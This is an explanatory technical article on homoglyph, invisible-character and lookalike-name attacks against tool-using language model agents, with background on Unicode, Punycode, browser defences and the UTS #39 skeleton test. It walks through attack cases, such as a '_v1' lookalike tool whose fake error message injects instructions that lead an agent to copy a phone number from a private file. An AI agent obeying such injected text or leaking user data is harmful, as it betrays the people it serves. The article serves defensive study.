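# Homoglyph and Confusable-Identifier Attacks on Tool-Using Language Model Agents

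## What are confusable strings, and why do they matter to an agent that uses tools?

A confusable string is text that a reader can mistake for different text. The mistake matters most when the text is an identifier, such as the name of a website, user account or program. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines identifiers as strings that refer to specific entities within an application, with each identifier leading to at most one entity. Someone who registers an identifier that closely resembles a trusted one can receive visits, messages or payments meant for the original.

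An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools through surrounding software. It might search the web, send email or move files, and it begins nearly every such action by writing a name. If one character of that name is wrong, the agent may act on the wrong target, for example by emailing a stranger.

### One name, two byte sequences

Unicode, the standard that almost all current software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point, which programmers write in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+". The Latin small letter "a" is U+0061. A glyph is the shape that a font draws for a character. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* leaves glyphs to font makers, so the standard does not determine what a character looks like.

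Unicode also sorts letters into scripts, which are writing systems such as Latin, Greek and Cyrillic. Letters from different scripts have different code points even when they look the same. The Cyrillic small letter "а" is U+0430, and most fonts draw it exactly like the Latin "a".

Giving all lookalikes a single code would remove the problem, but programs could no longer convert some letters to lowercase correctly. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* gives the example of the capital letters B (Latin) and Beta (Greek), which look the same in most fonts but have quite different lowercase forms, "b" and "β". Many older character sets also gave such letters separate codes. The consortium never reassigns or removes a code point once it has assigned a character to it, so the existing lookalikes are permanent.

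To store or send text, software turns code points into bytes, most often with the encoding UTF-8. Characters from ASCII, the old set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte each. A Cyrillic letter takes two, and the Unicode Consortium gives the bytes for U+0430 as D0 B0. Here is the reserved name example.com, followed by the same name with a Cyrillic "а" in third place:

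| As displayed | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| `example.com` | 65 78 **61** 6D 70 6C 65 2E 63 6F 6D |
| `exаmple.com` | 65 78 **D0 B0** 6D 70 6C 65 2E 63 6F 6D |

The names differ in length as well as content, eleven bytes against twelve, and a program that compares them will treat them as unrelated. (The domain name system looks up the Cyrillic version in an ASCII encoding called Punycode. The encoded form differs from example.com too.)

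The two versions of "a" are homoglyphs, which are glyphs that are indistinguishable or highly similar but have different code points. *Data interference* (2025), a study of corpus linguistics, takes this definition from the linguists Moran and Cysouw. "Confusable" is a wider term that also covers sequences such as "rn", which can look like "m".

### How an agent calls a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that servers use to advertise tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the post also reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

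The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates the cycle with a weather service.

1. The client, which is the part of the agent's software that talks to servers, sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with tool metadata: the name `get_weather`, a description of what the tool does, and an input format with one required field, `location`.
2. The client puts this metadata into the model's input, along with the user's request and the metadata of every other connected tool.
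3. The model chooses a tool and writes a call, in this case the name `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.
4. The client sends the call to a server as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the function.
5. The server returns text giving the temperature and conditions. The client passes the text to the model, which may answer the user or start another call.

The model only writes strings, and other software uses them to call the weather service. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined several host applications, including the coding tools Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and found that they ran tools with whatever parameters the model supplied, without checking them further.

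The specification recommends, but does not require, that tool names contain only ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, which would exclude a Cyrillic "а". The protocol's official Python kit, documented in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, logs a warning about a name with other characters and then registers the tool anyway. The recommendation also applies only to the name, so a tool's display title and description are free text.

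A permitted name also does not identify which server provides a tool. Names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier. It advises against using a server's self-reported name for this purpose, because another server may report the same one.

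Tool names also reach more software than they used to. Since the July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has required clients to copy the tool name into a header of each web request, so that gateways can route and authorize calls without opening the message. A gateway's rule for `get_weather` applies only if the header matches that name exactly.

### Three readers of one string

When an agent uses tools, people, the model, and other software each process a tool name or web address differently. A person sees shapes on a screen, the model receives tokens (numbered units of text produced by a tokenizer), and software compares exact bytes. A deceptive string works when two of them identify it differently.

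Ordinary web fraud exploits the difference between what a person sees and what software processes. Agents have the same weakness wherever a person has to approve an action. The approval box appears to show example.com, the person agrees, and the software connects to the address with the Cyrillic letter. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the call's inputs before making it. This safeguard depends on how the application displays those inputs. By default, every host in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* except Cline showed condensed summaries, with details such as the call's parameters collapsed. A user of those hosts might approve a call without seeing the string at all.

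Agents add a possible mismatch between model and software, because the model could treat two spellings as the same word while the client treats them as two tools. The model might accept an impostor's name as the familiar one, or it might replace an unusual but correct name with the common spelling.

A person and a model can also interpret the same text differently. This sometimes helps the defender, because a Cyrillic letter that no user would notice may reach the model as an unusual token. It helps the attacker when the text contains characters that the screen does not show.

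This scheme does not cover deception by an attacker's server that offers a tool with a name byte-for-byte identical to a legitimate tool's. All three readers agree on the string, but it no longer identifies a single tool, and inspecting its characters cannot fix that.

### Four kinds of deceptive string

People often group four different problems together as "lookalike strings", but a defence against one may do nothing about another.

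| Kind | Published example | What a person sees | Does the ASCII rule for tool names exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-script homoglyph | Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | Usually no difference | Yes |
| Lookalike within ASCII | "1" for "l", "rn" for "m" | A slight difference, depending on the font | No |
| Invisible character | A zero-width space inside "admin" | No difference | Yes |
| Name similar in meaning | A tool name with "_v1" added | An obvious difference | No |

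Cross-script homoglyphs get most of the attention, perhaps more than they deserve. The Unicode Consortium cautions that people often overstate their role in spoofing. It says most phishing relies on social engineering or on plainly misleading names, such as a bank's name with "secure" in front of it, and that a spoof only needs to be approximately right to succeed. This advice concerns human victims, and whether it also applies to models has to be tested.

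Invisible characters are code points that normally display nothing. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, the developer paultendo describes a username that appears as "admin" but has a zero-width space between the "d" and the "m", so a database stores it as a different name. An attacker can also use invisible characters to hide whole messages from a person while leaving them in the text that a model receives, which isn't possible with homoglyphs because they are visible.

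Names can be similar in meaning yet easy to tell apart by eye. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a collection of test attacks on agents, pairs the legitimate tool `get_pubmed_article_metadata` with a malicious one called `get_pubmed_article_metadata_v1`. It is hard to know which tool is the right one because "v1" looks like an ordinary version label. Unicode's skeleton test, which checks whether two strings could look alike, does not address this problem.

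### Where identifiers enter an agent

Tool and server names come in through the metadata at the start of the cycle. Identifiers appear next in call arguments, such as the recipient of an email, a file path, or the name of a software package to install. The model must copy some of these exactly from an earlier result. In one example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a shopping service returns a basket identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to reproduce in every later call that adds an item.

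An agent receives web addresses from users, search results and tools. A tool's result can include a link with both a readable name and an address. A person is likely to look at the name, while software fetches the address.

Retrieved text contains the names of organisations, authors and publications, which the agent may repeat to the user as citations. A misleading name in a citation can deceive the user even if the agent calls no further tool. The agent can also use an address from a retrieved document as the argument of its next call, and then cite that address as a source, without anyone having typed it.

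### Misdirection without an injected instruction

Much of the writing on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls the injection direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He argues that the weakness may never go away entirely, because a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent boundary between instructions and data.

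The nonprofit OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 update to its list of risks for language model applications, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases.

A deceptive name can be the first step in an injection attack. In the PubMed example, the similar name leads the agent to call the malicious tool, which returns a fake error message containing instructions. The agent follows them and copies a phone number out of a private file. An attacker can also use a deceptive name without injecting instructions. If the tool had instead returned a plausible but false answer, a filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands would have found none.

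Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested this kind of failure, which they call tool-provider misbinding. A request meant for one provider's tool goes to another's. Their attacker only runs a second server whose tools the agent can also see, without breaking into any system. When the attacker's tool had the same name and description as the legitimate tool and accepted the same inputs, three of the five models chose the attacker's tool in all 50 trials. The copied description was an ordinary sentence about fetching a dataset and contained no command. When the attacker copied only the name, and used an unrelated description and unsuitable inputs, the attack succeeded in at most one of 50 trials for any model.

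These trials used exact copies of a name, not lookalikes. They show that an agent can go to the wrong provider without any injected instruction, but they did not test whether a name with one Cyrillic letter would mislead a model as easily.

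## How were lookalike characters used before agents, and how well were they stopped?

Lookalike letters first became a practical security problem in domain names. Browser makers and domain registries have worked on it for more than twenty years, and compiler developers joined them later. Many of the defences now proposed for agents come from that work, and some rely on a person looking at the name.

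### How a Cyrillic letter gets into a domain name

Computers find websites through the domain name system (DNS), which traditionally used only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. An internationalized domain name (IDN) contains characters outside this set, such as Cyrillic or Chinese ones. Browsers convert these names into Punycode, which uses only the traditional characters, before looking them up, so engineers did not have to rebuild the DNS. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, part of the documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and Edge are built, gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at.

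The browser converts each label (the text between two dots) separately. It converts the lookalike of example.com with a Cyrillic "а" in third place as follows.

1. The browser copies the ASCII letters in order, which gives `exmple`, and adds a hyphen.
2. It works out a number that records the missing letter and its position. The Cyrillic "а" has the decimal code 1,072, which is 944 places after 128, where the non-ASCII characters begin. A string of six letters has seven positions where another letter could go, and Punycode numbers them from zero, so this letter belongs in position 2. The number is 944 × 7 + 2 = 6,610.
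3. It writes that number using a to z for the values 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 for 26 to 35, with the smallest place first. The result is `4nf`, because 30 + 13 × 35 + 5 × 35² = 6,610.
4. It puts `xn--` in front, so the full name becomes `xn--exmple-4nf.com`.

Software can reverse every step, so the two names stay distinct in the DNS. People can confuse them only when a browser turns the Punycode back into the original letters.

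The IDN standard of 2003 included a clean-up step before Punycode, called Nameprep. It converts capitals to lowercase and replaces certain variant characters, such as the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting, with ordinary ones, but it leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged. Paul Hoffman and Marc Blanchet explained in *Preparation of Internationalized Strings* (2002), the specification on which Nameprep is based, that nobody can match similar-looking characters without a lot of context, such as which font is in use. Two letters may look identical in one typeface and different in another, or match only in italics, but a domain name has to lead to the same place whichever font displays it.

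Merging lookalikes would also mean choosing which letter to keep. If the standard turned every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, ordinary Russian names would become mixtures of two alphabets. The opposite choice would do the same to English names. In 2010, a revised standard replaced Nameprep with rules about which characters a name may contain, but it does not merge lookalikes either. That left the problem to browser makers and the registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com.

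### The demonstrations of 2002, 2005 and 2017

*The Homograph Attack* (2002), by Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, described the attack before the standard for internationalized domain names (IDNs) was finished. The two researchers registered a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. Browsers at the time generally needed extra software to open such names, so the experiment mainly showed that a registry would accept one. They suggested that browsers highlight names that mix alphabets, but browser makers added IDN support over the next few years without this protection.

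In February 2005 Eric Johanson presented a working lookalike-domain attack at ShmooCon, a hacker conference. He used the address paypal.com with a Cyrillic letter as its first "a". Firefox, Opera and Safari displayed it as paypal.com and opened a page unrelated to PayPal. Internet Explorer, by far the most popular browser, was unaffected only because it did not yet support internationalized domain names (IDNs).

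This time the browsers changed how they displayed IDNs. Mozilla first made Firefox show all of them as Punycode, then restored native letters only under domain endings whose registries had acceptable rules against lookalikes. When Microsoft added IDNs to Internet Explorer in 2006, it showed native letters only for languages that the user had set up on the computer. Over time the main browsers came to rely on a check for mixed scripts. They display a name that combines Latin and Cyrillic letters as Punycode, because such names have little legitimate use.

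A name written entirely in Cyrillic passes that check. In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Zheng (2017) showed this by registering `xn--80ak6aa92e.com`, a domain whose label of five Cyrillic letters looked like "apple" in Chrome, Firefox and Opera. In the font that Chrome and Firefox used, the fake address was indistinguishable from the real one. Safari was not vulnerable, but Internet Explorer was on any computer set up for Russian or another language written in Cyrillic.

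Zheng had reported the problem to Google and Mozilla on 20 January 2017. Chrome's developers finished a fix on 24 March and released it in Chrome 58. Mozilla decided not to change Firefox. It said that software could not detect lookalikes written wholly in one script, and that its list of approved domain endings had become unworkable as new endings multiplied. It concluded that the owners of well-known .com names would have to find and register the lookalikes themselves. Firefox users could protect themselves by changing a hidden setting to make the browser always show Punycode.

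The same link could look fraudulent in one browser's address bar and genuine in another's. Krebs on Security (2018) demonstrated this by inviting readers to click on a Cyrillic imitation of ca.com, the address of a large software company.

### When a browser shows the native letters

Chrome now runs each label through a series of tests and displays Punycode if the label fails any of them. Chromium lists more than a dozen steps, of which these matter most for lookalikes:

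| Test | Chrome shows Punycode when |
|---|---|
| Permitted characters | A character is outside Unicode's set for identifiers, or on Chrome's own list of banned characters |
| Mixed scripts | The label combines Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters with one another |
| Whole-script lookalikes | Every letter is a known lookalike, and the domain ending is not one where that script is common |
| Popular sites | The name, stripped of accents and reduced to its Unicode skeleton, matches that of a well-known domain |

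The test for mixed scripts makes exceptions for languages that need them. Japanese text routinely combines three scripts and often includes Latin letters, so Chrome allows ASCII letters beside Japanese, Chinese or Korean characters. These rules resemble one of the Unicode Consortium's restriction levels for identifiers.

Whole-script lookalikes are harder to judge because nothing about their characters is irregular. A short Russian word, or the initials of a Russian company, may use only letters that have Latin lookalikes. The name is then both a valid Russian name and a possible disguise, and a program can't tell from the letters alone which the owner intended. Chrome therefore also considers the domain ending. It shows the Cyrillic letters under .ru or .ua, where Cyrillic names are common, but not under .com, where it treats the name as a disguise.

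Mozilla was right that no program can settle these cases from the text alone. But Chrome's rule was worth having because it stopped the "apple" demonstration. Its drawback is fairly small: if every letter in a legitimate Cyrillic name under .com has a Latin lookalike, visitors see a string of apparently random characters instead of the name.

Showing Punycode for every IDN would be simpler, but Punycode names all tend to look the same and mean nothing to people who could have read the original script, as a developer at Mozilla pointed out on its bug tracker. A Russian reader might notice a misspelling in a Russian address but would be unlikely to notice one changed character after "xn--". Protecting English-language brands this way would therefore make Russian or Chinese ones easier to imitate. The same developer rejected a ban on accented Latin letters and thought Chrome's comparison with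 popular sites was the best practical approach.

Chrome has a second defence that does not rely on the address bar. The browser blocks the page with a full-page warning if its domain name has the same skeleton as a site the user has recently engaged with or one of the 500 most popular domains. It skips the warning for sites the user already visits regularly, and anyone who sees the warning can click "Ignore" and continue.

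### Registries and certificates

Browsers would have less to do if domain registries refused lookalike names. According to Chromium, some do, mostly by restricting which characters they accept, but many do not.

Verisign, the company that runs the .com and .net registries, tightened its rules only in 2020, after Matt Hamilton, a researcher at the security company Soluble, found that it accepted certain lookalikes that Unicode classifies as Latin letters. A ban on mixing scripts does not stop these, because the whole name counts as Latin. The Register's *It has been 15 years, and we're still reporting homograph attacks* (2020) reported that more than a dozen websites with HTTPS certificates were already posing as real ones, and that Soluble had worked with Verisign to block such registrations. In a statement published by TechSpective (2020), Verisign said the change had been approved by ICANN,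 which coordinates the domain name system. Verisign promised to prevent the specific types of registration in Hamilton's report, but not all lookalikes.

A lookalike domain could get a certificate, and with it the padlock that people had learned for years to treat as a sign of safety. In 2017 the security company Wordfence registered a lookalike of epic.com, the address of a medical supplier. iTnews' *Unicode flaw in Chrome and Firefox aids phishing* reports that Wordfence then obtained a free certificate for it from Let's Encrypt, and that Chrome and Firefox labelled the fake site "secure". Let's Encrypt issued the certificate correctly, because a basic certificate confirms that the connection goes to whoever controls the domain, and Wordfence controlled the lookalike.

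A certificate contains the Punycode name, so an alert visitor could still discover the deception. Fortune (2017) explained that Chrome users could view the certificate by opening the menu and selecting "more tools", "developer tools", "security", and then "view certificate". Few people are likely to do that before each login.

### The gaps found in October 2026

Chrome's tests compare names against lists, which can be incomplete. In October 2026 Ian Muscat and Leanne Briffa, of the domain-monitoring company Have I Been Squatted, published two characters that the tests miss. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the researchers registered 20 demonstration domains imitating Apple, SpaceX, Okta, Nike and other brands. Chrome and Edge displayed the domains in native letters, and the method still worked in Chrome 154 at the time of the research.

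Two checks failed. The test for whole-script lookalikes applies only when every letter is on a list of known lookalikes, and one of the characters was missing from that list. The comparison with popular sites, which covers almost 8,500 domains, failed because both characters carry a small extra mark that remains when Chrome computes the skeleton. The result therefore did not match the genuine name.

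The full-page warning caught only some of the remaining cases. According to Antipov, it checks for exact matches, single substitutions and swapped neighbouring characters, so a name that differs in more ways can get through. Short names also get less protection, and one four-letter imitation could open without a warning if the user had never visited the real site.

These imitations are less convincing than Zheng's. Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable* notes that the fake Apple address is slightly different from the real one, and it still describes Chromium's rules as the most advanced of their kind. A careful reader could spot the extra mark, but the fake may still deceive people because, according to the Unicode Consortium, a spoof only has to be approximately right.

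The researchers also tested email. Gmail displayed all 20 sender domains in native letters, while Outlook's web version displayed them as Punycode. The tests did not cover spam filters, sender reputation systems or link scanners, any of which might have stopped a real message.

There is no sign so far that attackers are using the method widely. Have I Been Squatted owns all 20 domains, and they lead to harmless pages. Its search of .com found 161,894 pairs in which an IDN resembles an ASCII name, but the figure is a poor measure of crime because it would include legitimate names in other languages and lookalikes that companies registered to protect themselves. Antipov reports no response from Google or Microsoft, and no date for a fix.

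### Lookalike names in source code

Programmers face the same problem when they review code. Many programming languages allow function names to contain letters from almost any script. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, distinguishes those names by code point, so two different functions can have names that look identical. *Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities*, by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson (2021), examined this problem. Most of the publicity went to an attack that uses invisible characters to reorder text on the screen, but the paper also described a homoglyph attack, which was listed separately in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2021-42694.

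The homoglyph attack needs two functions whose names look identical. In the paper's C++ example, both appear to be called `sayHello`, but one name contains a Cyrillic letter. One function prints a greeting and the other a farewell. A reviewer reading the call cannot see which one will run.

In a real project, the attacker would probably hide the second function in a package the project already imports. A proposed change to the project then calls the lookalike, for instance in place of a function that checks a password. The reviewer sees what looks like a familiar name and approves the change. The compiler finds a function that matches the name exactly, so it reports no error.

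The need for that second function limits the attack. If the attacker only changes a letter in the call, the compiler finds no function of that name and stops. The attacker has to get code into two places, or into one place where nobody looks closely. Someone who can put code into a trusted package often has easier ways to do damage, although a lookalike name may go unnoticed for longer.

Compiler developers disagreed about who was responsible for fixing this. Rust already had the most relevant protection. Since it began accepting non-ASCII names earlier in 2021, it had warned by default about names that could be confused with one another. Its emergency release after the paper dealt with the invisible characters. GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, likewise added a warning about text direction. Developers of the rival compiler Clang added a check for confusable names in 2022, but put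 it in clang-tidy, a separate tool that programmers have to choose to run.

Russ Cox, who then led development of the Go language, argued in *On "Trojan Source" Attacks* (2021) that the remedy belonged in editors and code review tools rather than compilers, because the deception happens when a person reads the code. Microsoft took this approach with its Visual Studio Code editor, which began highlighting ambiguous and invisible characters by default at the end of 2021. GitHub added a banner to files containing characters that change text direction, but the banner does not flag lookalikes such as the Cyrillic "а".

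Editor highlighting shares a weakness with Punycode. Programmers who write comments or names in Russian or Greek see many warnings about harmless characters and may turn the feature off.

### Who had to be looking

Some of these protections only show a message, which a person has to notice and understand. Others stop the wrong connection or login automatically.

| Protection | What a person still has to do |
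|---|---|
| Punycode in the address bar | Notice it and know what it means |
| HTTPS certificate | Open the details and read the name |
| Full-page browser warning | Refrain from clicking past it |
| Highlighting in an editor | Notice it during the review |
| Compiler warning | Read it, unless the project treats warnings as errors |
| Registry refusal | Nothing |
| Password manager or passkey | Nothing, provided they don't type in a password by hand |

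The defence in the last entry still works well. A password manager stores each password with the exact domain it belongs to, so it will not fill in the password for apple.com on a page from any other address, however similar the address looks. Zheng recommended one in 2017 for this reason. Passkeys go further by replacing the password with a cryptographic key tied to the real site, so the user has no password to type by mistake. Antipov lists them among the defences against the 2026 lookalikes, which the browser displays convincingly.

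An agent that fetches a page with a direct web request has no address bar, so Chromium's display rules and full-page warning never run, and no one sees the Punycode. An agent that operates a real browser may keep some of these protections, depending on whether it reads the address and how it handles a warning page. An agent's approval box doesn't have to follow any browser's display rules.

Exact matching by software works as well for an agent as for a person, but password managers and passkeys apply it only at login. They don't protect an agent that reads a false article on a lookalike site and repeats it to the user, because the agent never logs in.

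## How does Unicode detect confusable strings?

Chrome's tests for permitted characters, mixed scripts and lookalike names draw on *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard #39, or UTS #39). The Unicode Consortium's current version, version 18, is dated 27 August 2026. UTS #39 is separate from the main Unicode Standard, so software can handle Unicode text correctly without running any of these checks. Developers who adopt the checks may change the lists of characters if they document the changes, so two products that follow UTS #39 can give different results for the same name.

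A program can check a name's characters and scripts using only the name itself. The skeleton test compares two names, so the program also needs a list of names that someone might imitate, such as popular websites or the tools already connected to an agent.

### Which characters a name may contain

The General Security Profile in UTS #39 marks every code point as Allowed or Restricted in identifiers. Allowed characters are mostly letters and digits from scripts in widespread everyday use, plus a few others that some language needs, such as the middle dot in Catalan. Restricted characters include invisible characters, obsolete and technical symbols, styled letters such as mathematical bold, and all the letters of scripts that few people use today.

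Most software uses the Allowed set as a filter on top of its own rules about names. Developers of a programming language or website, for example, keep the characters that both permit, then add back any that their system requires, such as "$".

The profile allows the Cyrillic "а" because millions of people write in Cyrillic every day. It removes many rarer lookalikes, which somewhat disadvantages people who use the scripts they come from. The registry that runs Indonesia's .id domains asked for a higher status for the Balinese and Buginese scripts, and suggested that Buginese's current classification was holding back its adoption. In 2026 a Unicode Consortium working group recommended no change for either. It replied that a script must be in everyday use before its status can be raised, and that it had found only one small website with body text in Buginese.

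Invisible characters are hard to restrict because some languages need them. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. One example in UTS #39 is a word that means "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. Since version 15, the profile has restricted the non-joiner and its counterpart, the zero-width joiner. To support Persian or Sinhala properly, software can still accept them between particular kinds of letters, where they usually change how the word looks. But in Tamil, most of the sequences these rules permit look the same with or without the invisible character.

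### Testing for mixed scripts

A program that rejected every name containing two scripts would reject ordinary Japanese. UTS #39 avoids this by working with sets of scripts:

1. Look up the script or scripts that use each character.
2. Add an entry for any writing system that combines several scripts. Hiragana and katakana letters, for instance, both gain the entry "Japanese".
3. Count digits, punctuation and other shared characters as belonging to every script.
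4. Find the entries that all the characters have in common. If there are none, the name is mixed-script.

The name `example` is single-script because all seven letters are Latin. Replacing the "a" with a Cyrillic one makes the name mixed-script, because no single script then covers all of it. A Japanese name in hiragana and katakana counts as single-script because its letters share the entry "Japanese". The Unicode Consortium admits that the term "single-script" is a little misleading for such a name. The term means that all the characters share at least one entry.

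The single-script check misses some confusable strings because it counts digits as part of every script. "Circ1e", with the digit 1 in place of the "l", is single-script. So is a name written entirely in the mathematical letters that Unicode provides for formulas, because those also count as part of every script. The General Security Profile would reject the mathematical letters, but it allows ordinary letters and digits, so "Circ1e" passes both checks.

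### The restriction levels

UTS #39 combines the two checks into a scale of levels, so a developer can choose how much variety to accept. Each level also accepts everything that the levels above it in the table accept.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Names made only of ASCII characters |
| 2. Single Script | Names whose characters all share a script, such as a Russian word |
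| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin letters together with Japanese, Chinese or Korean ones |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin letters together with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts, such as "Toys-Я-Us" |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the profile |

`exаmple` with a Cyrillic "а" satisfies level 5 but none of the stricter levels, so a system set to any of levels 1 to 4 rejects it. The Model Context Protocol's recommendation for tool names is stricter than level 1 because it permits only some ASCII punctuation.

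UTS #39 has a separate test for numbers. Many scripts have their own digits, and the Bengali digit four resembles a Western 8, so an identifier that mixes the two systems can be read as the wrong number. The test finds the zero in each digit's number system. If the digits do not all have the same zero, the identifier mixes systems.

Unicode also has a profile for email addresses, which requires the part before the "@" to meet the restriction level the developer chose and not to mix number systems. The display name in front of the address may mix scripts freely and include emoji, so the profile gives little protection to an agent or person who trusts that name. Character checks also can't determine whether Mark@ and mark@ are the same account. Some mail servers treat them as one account and others as two, and the Unicode Consortium points out that software has no way to query a server for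 the rule it follows.

### How the skeleton test works

None of these checks can detect whether one name imitates another. For that, UTS #39 has a table called confusables.txt, which gives many characters a prototype, the letter or short sequence of letters that stands for everything with a similar shape. The Cyrillic "а" has the prototype Latin "a", and the joined letter "œ" has the prototype "oe". A character not in the table is its own prototype.

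To compute the skeleton of a name, UTS #39 prescribes four steps:

1. Decompose the text, which means splitting each accented letter into a plain letter and a separate accent. (The technical name for the result is NFD.)
2. Remove the characters that normally display nothing.
3. Replace each remaining character by its prototype.
4. Decompose again, in case the prototypes contain accented letters.

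Two names are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Here are the steps for the Latin name, the version with a Cyrillic "а", and a version in plain ASCII that has "rn" where the "m" should be:

| Step | `example` | `exаmple` (Cyrillic "а") | `exarnple` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decompose | No change | No change | No change |
| 2. Remove invisible characters | No change | No change | No change |
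| 3. Replace by prototypes | "m" becomes "rn" | "а" becomes Latin "a", and "m" becomes "rn" | No change |
| 4. Decompose again | No change | No change | No change |
| Skeleton | `exarnple` | `exarnple` | `exarnple` |

All three names match. The skeleton looks like a misspelling because the table can only map single characters to sequences, so it has to turn every "m" into "rn" to make the two equal. Other ASCII characters also have prototypes. The digit 1 becomes "l", so `examp1e` has the same skeleton. The test can therefore catch imitations that an ASCII-only rule allows.

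paultendo's threat model wrongly places "rn" and "m" outside the table's scope. The same developer notes elsewhere that one program removes exactly this mapping. The program is Ergo, a chat server, and according to paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, its developers dropped the mapping from "m" to "rn" to reduce false alarms. What the table does lack is a way to match two sequences when no single character resembles either of them. The Unicode Consortium gives the Tamil word "shri", which people can type with either of two different first letters. On some very common platforms the results look exactly the same, and the skeletons differ.

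#### What a skeleton is good for

Software should never show a skeleton to a user or use it as the corrected form of a name. A service that corrected names this way would rename every account containing an "m". Other skeletons may mix scripts and may contain characters that are not legal in an identifier. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, short values that programs use to compare data quickly.

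A database can store skeletons as an index for finding clashes, but its operator has to recompute them whenever they adopt a new version of the table, because prototypes can change. For the same reason, two services can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version.

Unicode's test classifies two strings as either confusable or not. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, even if A and C look different. For example, the Turkish dotless "ı" counts as confusable with an ordinary "i" because the two look the same once they carry an accent. The Unicode Consortium considered measuring how similar two characters are, but judged that this would need better data and much more computation. It accepts that the existing test is sometimes too broad.

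A yes-or-no test can also miss lookalike strings, because one small extra mark can change a string's skeleton. Chrome's comparison with popular sites missed some of the lookalike domains of October 2026 for this reason.

#### Text that runs right to left

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a name that mixes them with Latin letters or digits can appear on screen in a different order from its stored order. Two names with different stored orders can therefore look the same. UTS #39 handles this with a variant called bidiSkeleton, which puts the characters in display order, replaces brackets and similar signs with their mirror images where necessary, and then carries out the four steps.

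Whether two strings are confusable can depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. UTS #39 gives an example of two strings, each combining Latin or Greek with Hebrew and a digit, that look alike in a left-to-right paragraph but clearly different in a right-to-left one. The ordinary skeleton test assumes a left-to-right paragraph. Software can skip bidirectional reordering for names without right-to-left letters, such as `example`, because it doesn't change them.

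### Single-script, mixed-script and whole-script confusables

UTS #39 sorts confusable pairs by the scripts of the two names. Its labels describe the pair, although "mixed-script" also describes a single name such as `exаmple`.

| Pair | Class | Strictest level that accepts the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| `example` and `exarnple` | Single-script: the names have a script in common | ASCII-Only |
| `example` and `exаmple` (Cyrillic "а") | Mixed-script: no script fits both names | Minimally Restrictive |
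| `scope` and `ѕсоре` (all Cyrillic) | Whole-script: no script fits both, but each name is single-script | Single Script |

(Formally, whole-script confusables are a special case of mixed-script ones.)

The levels work well for the pair in the middle row, so a developer who worries only about names like `exаmple` may not need the skeleton test. `exarnple` passes every level, so only a comparison with the genuine name can expose it. An ASCII-only rule would block the Cyrillic `ѕсоре`, but it would also block every name written in Russian.

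A program can also check whether a name has any whole-script lookalike, without a list of names to protect. Ordinary words often have one because Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes, and the Unicode Consortium warns that this test will flag many legitimate strings. The Consortium suggests also considering context, as Chrome does with domain endings.

### Why normalization does not solve the problem

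Normalization does not reliably catch lookalikes, although programmers often hope it will. It converts different encodings of equivalent text to one form. Three of the standard forms are relevant here.

Unicode can store "ü" as one character, or as a plain "u" followed by a combining diaeresis. The two versions look identical and mean the same thing, so a program that compares names without normalizing them would treat one user as two. Of the normalization forms that fix this, NFD always uses the separate pieces, and NFC combines them wherever it can.

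Like NFC, NFKC combines letters with their accents. It also replaces full-width letters, superscript digits, joined letters (such as the "fi" in some printed text), and other styled or formatted variants with ordinary characters.

| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ü" | One character | "u" and a combining mark | One character |
| Full-width `ｅｘａｍｐｌｅ` | No change | No change | `example` |
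| `exаmple` with a Cyrillic "а" | No change | No change | No change |
| Long s, "ſ" | No change | No change | "s" |

NFKC converts the full-width "ａ" to the Latin "a" because they are the same letter in different widths, but it does not change the Cyrillic "а", which Unicode defines as a different letter.

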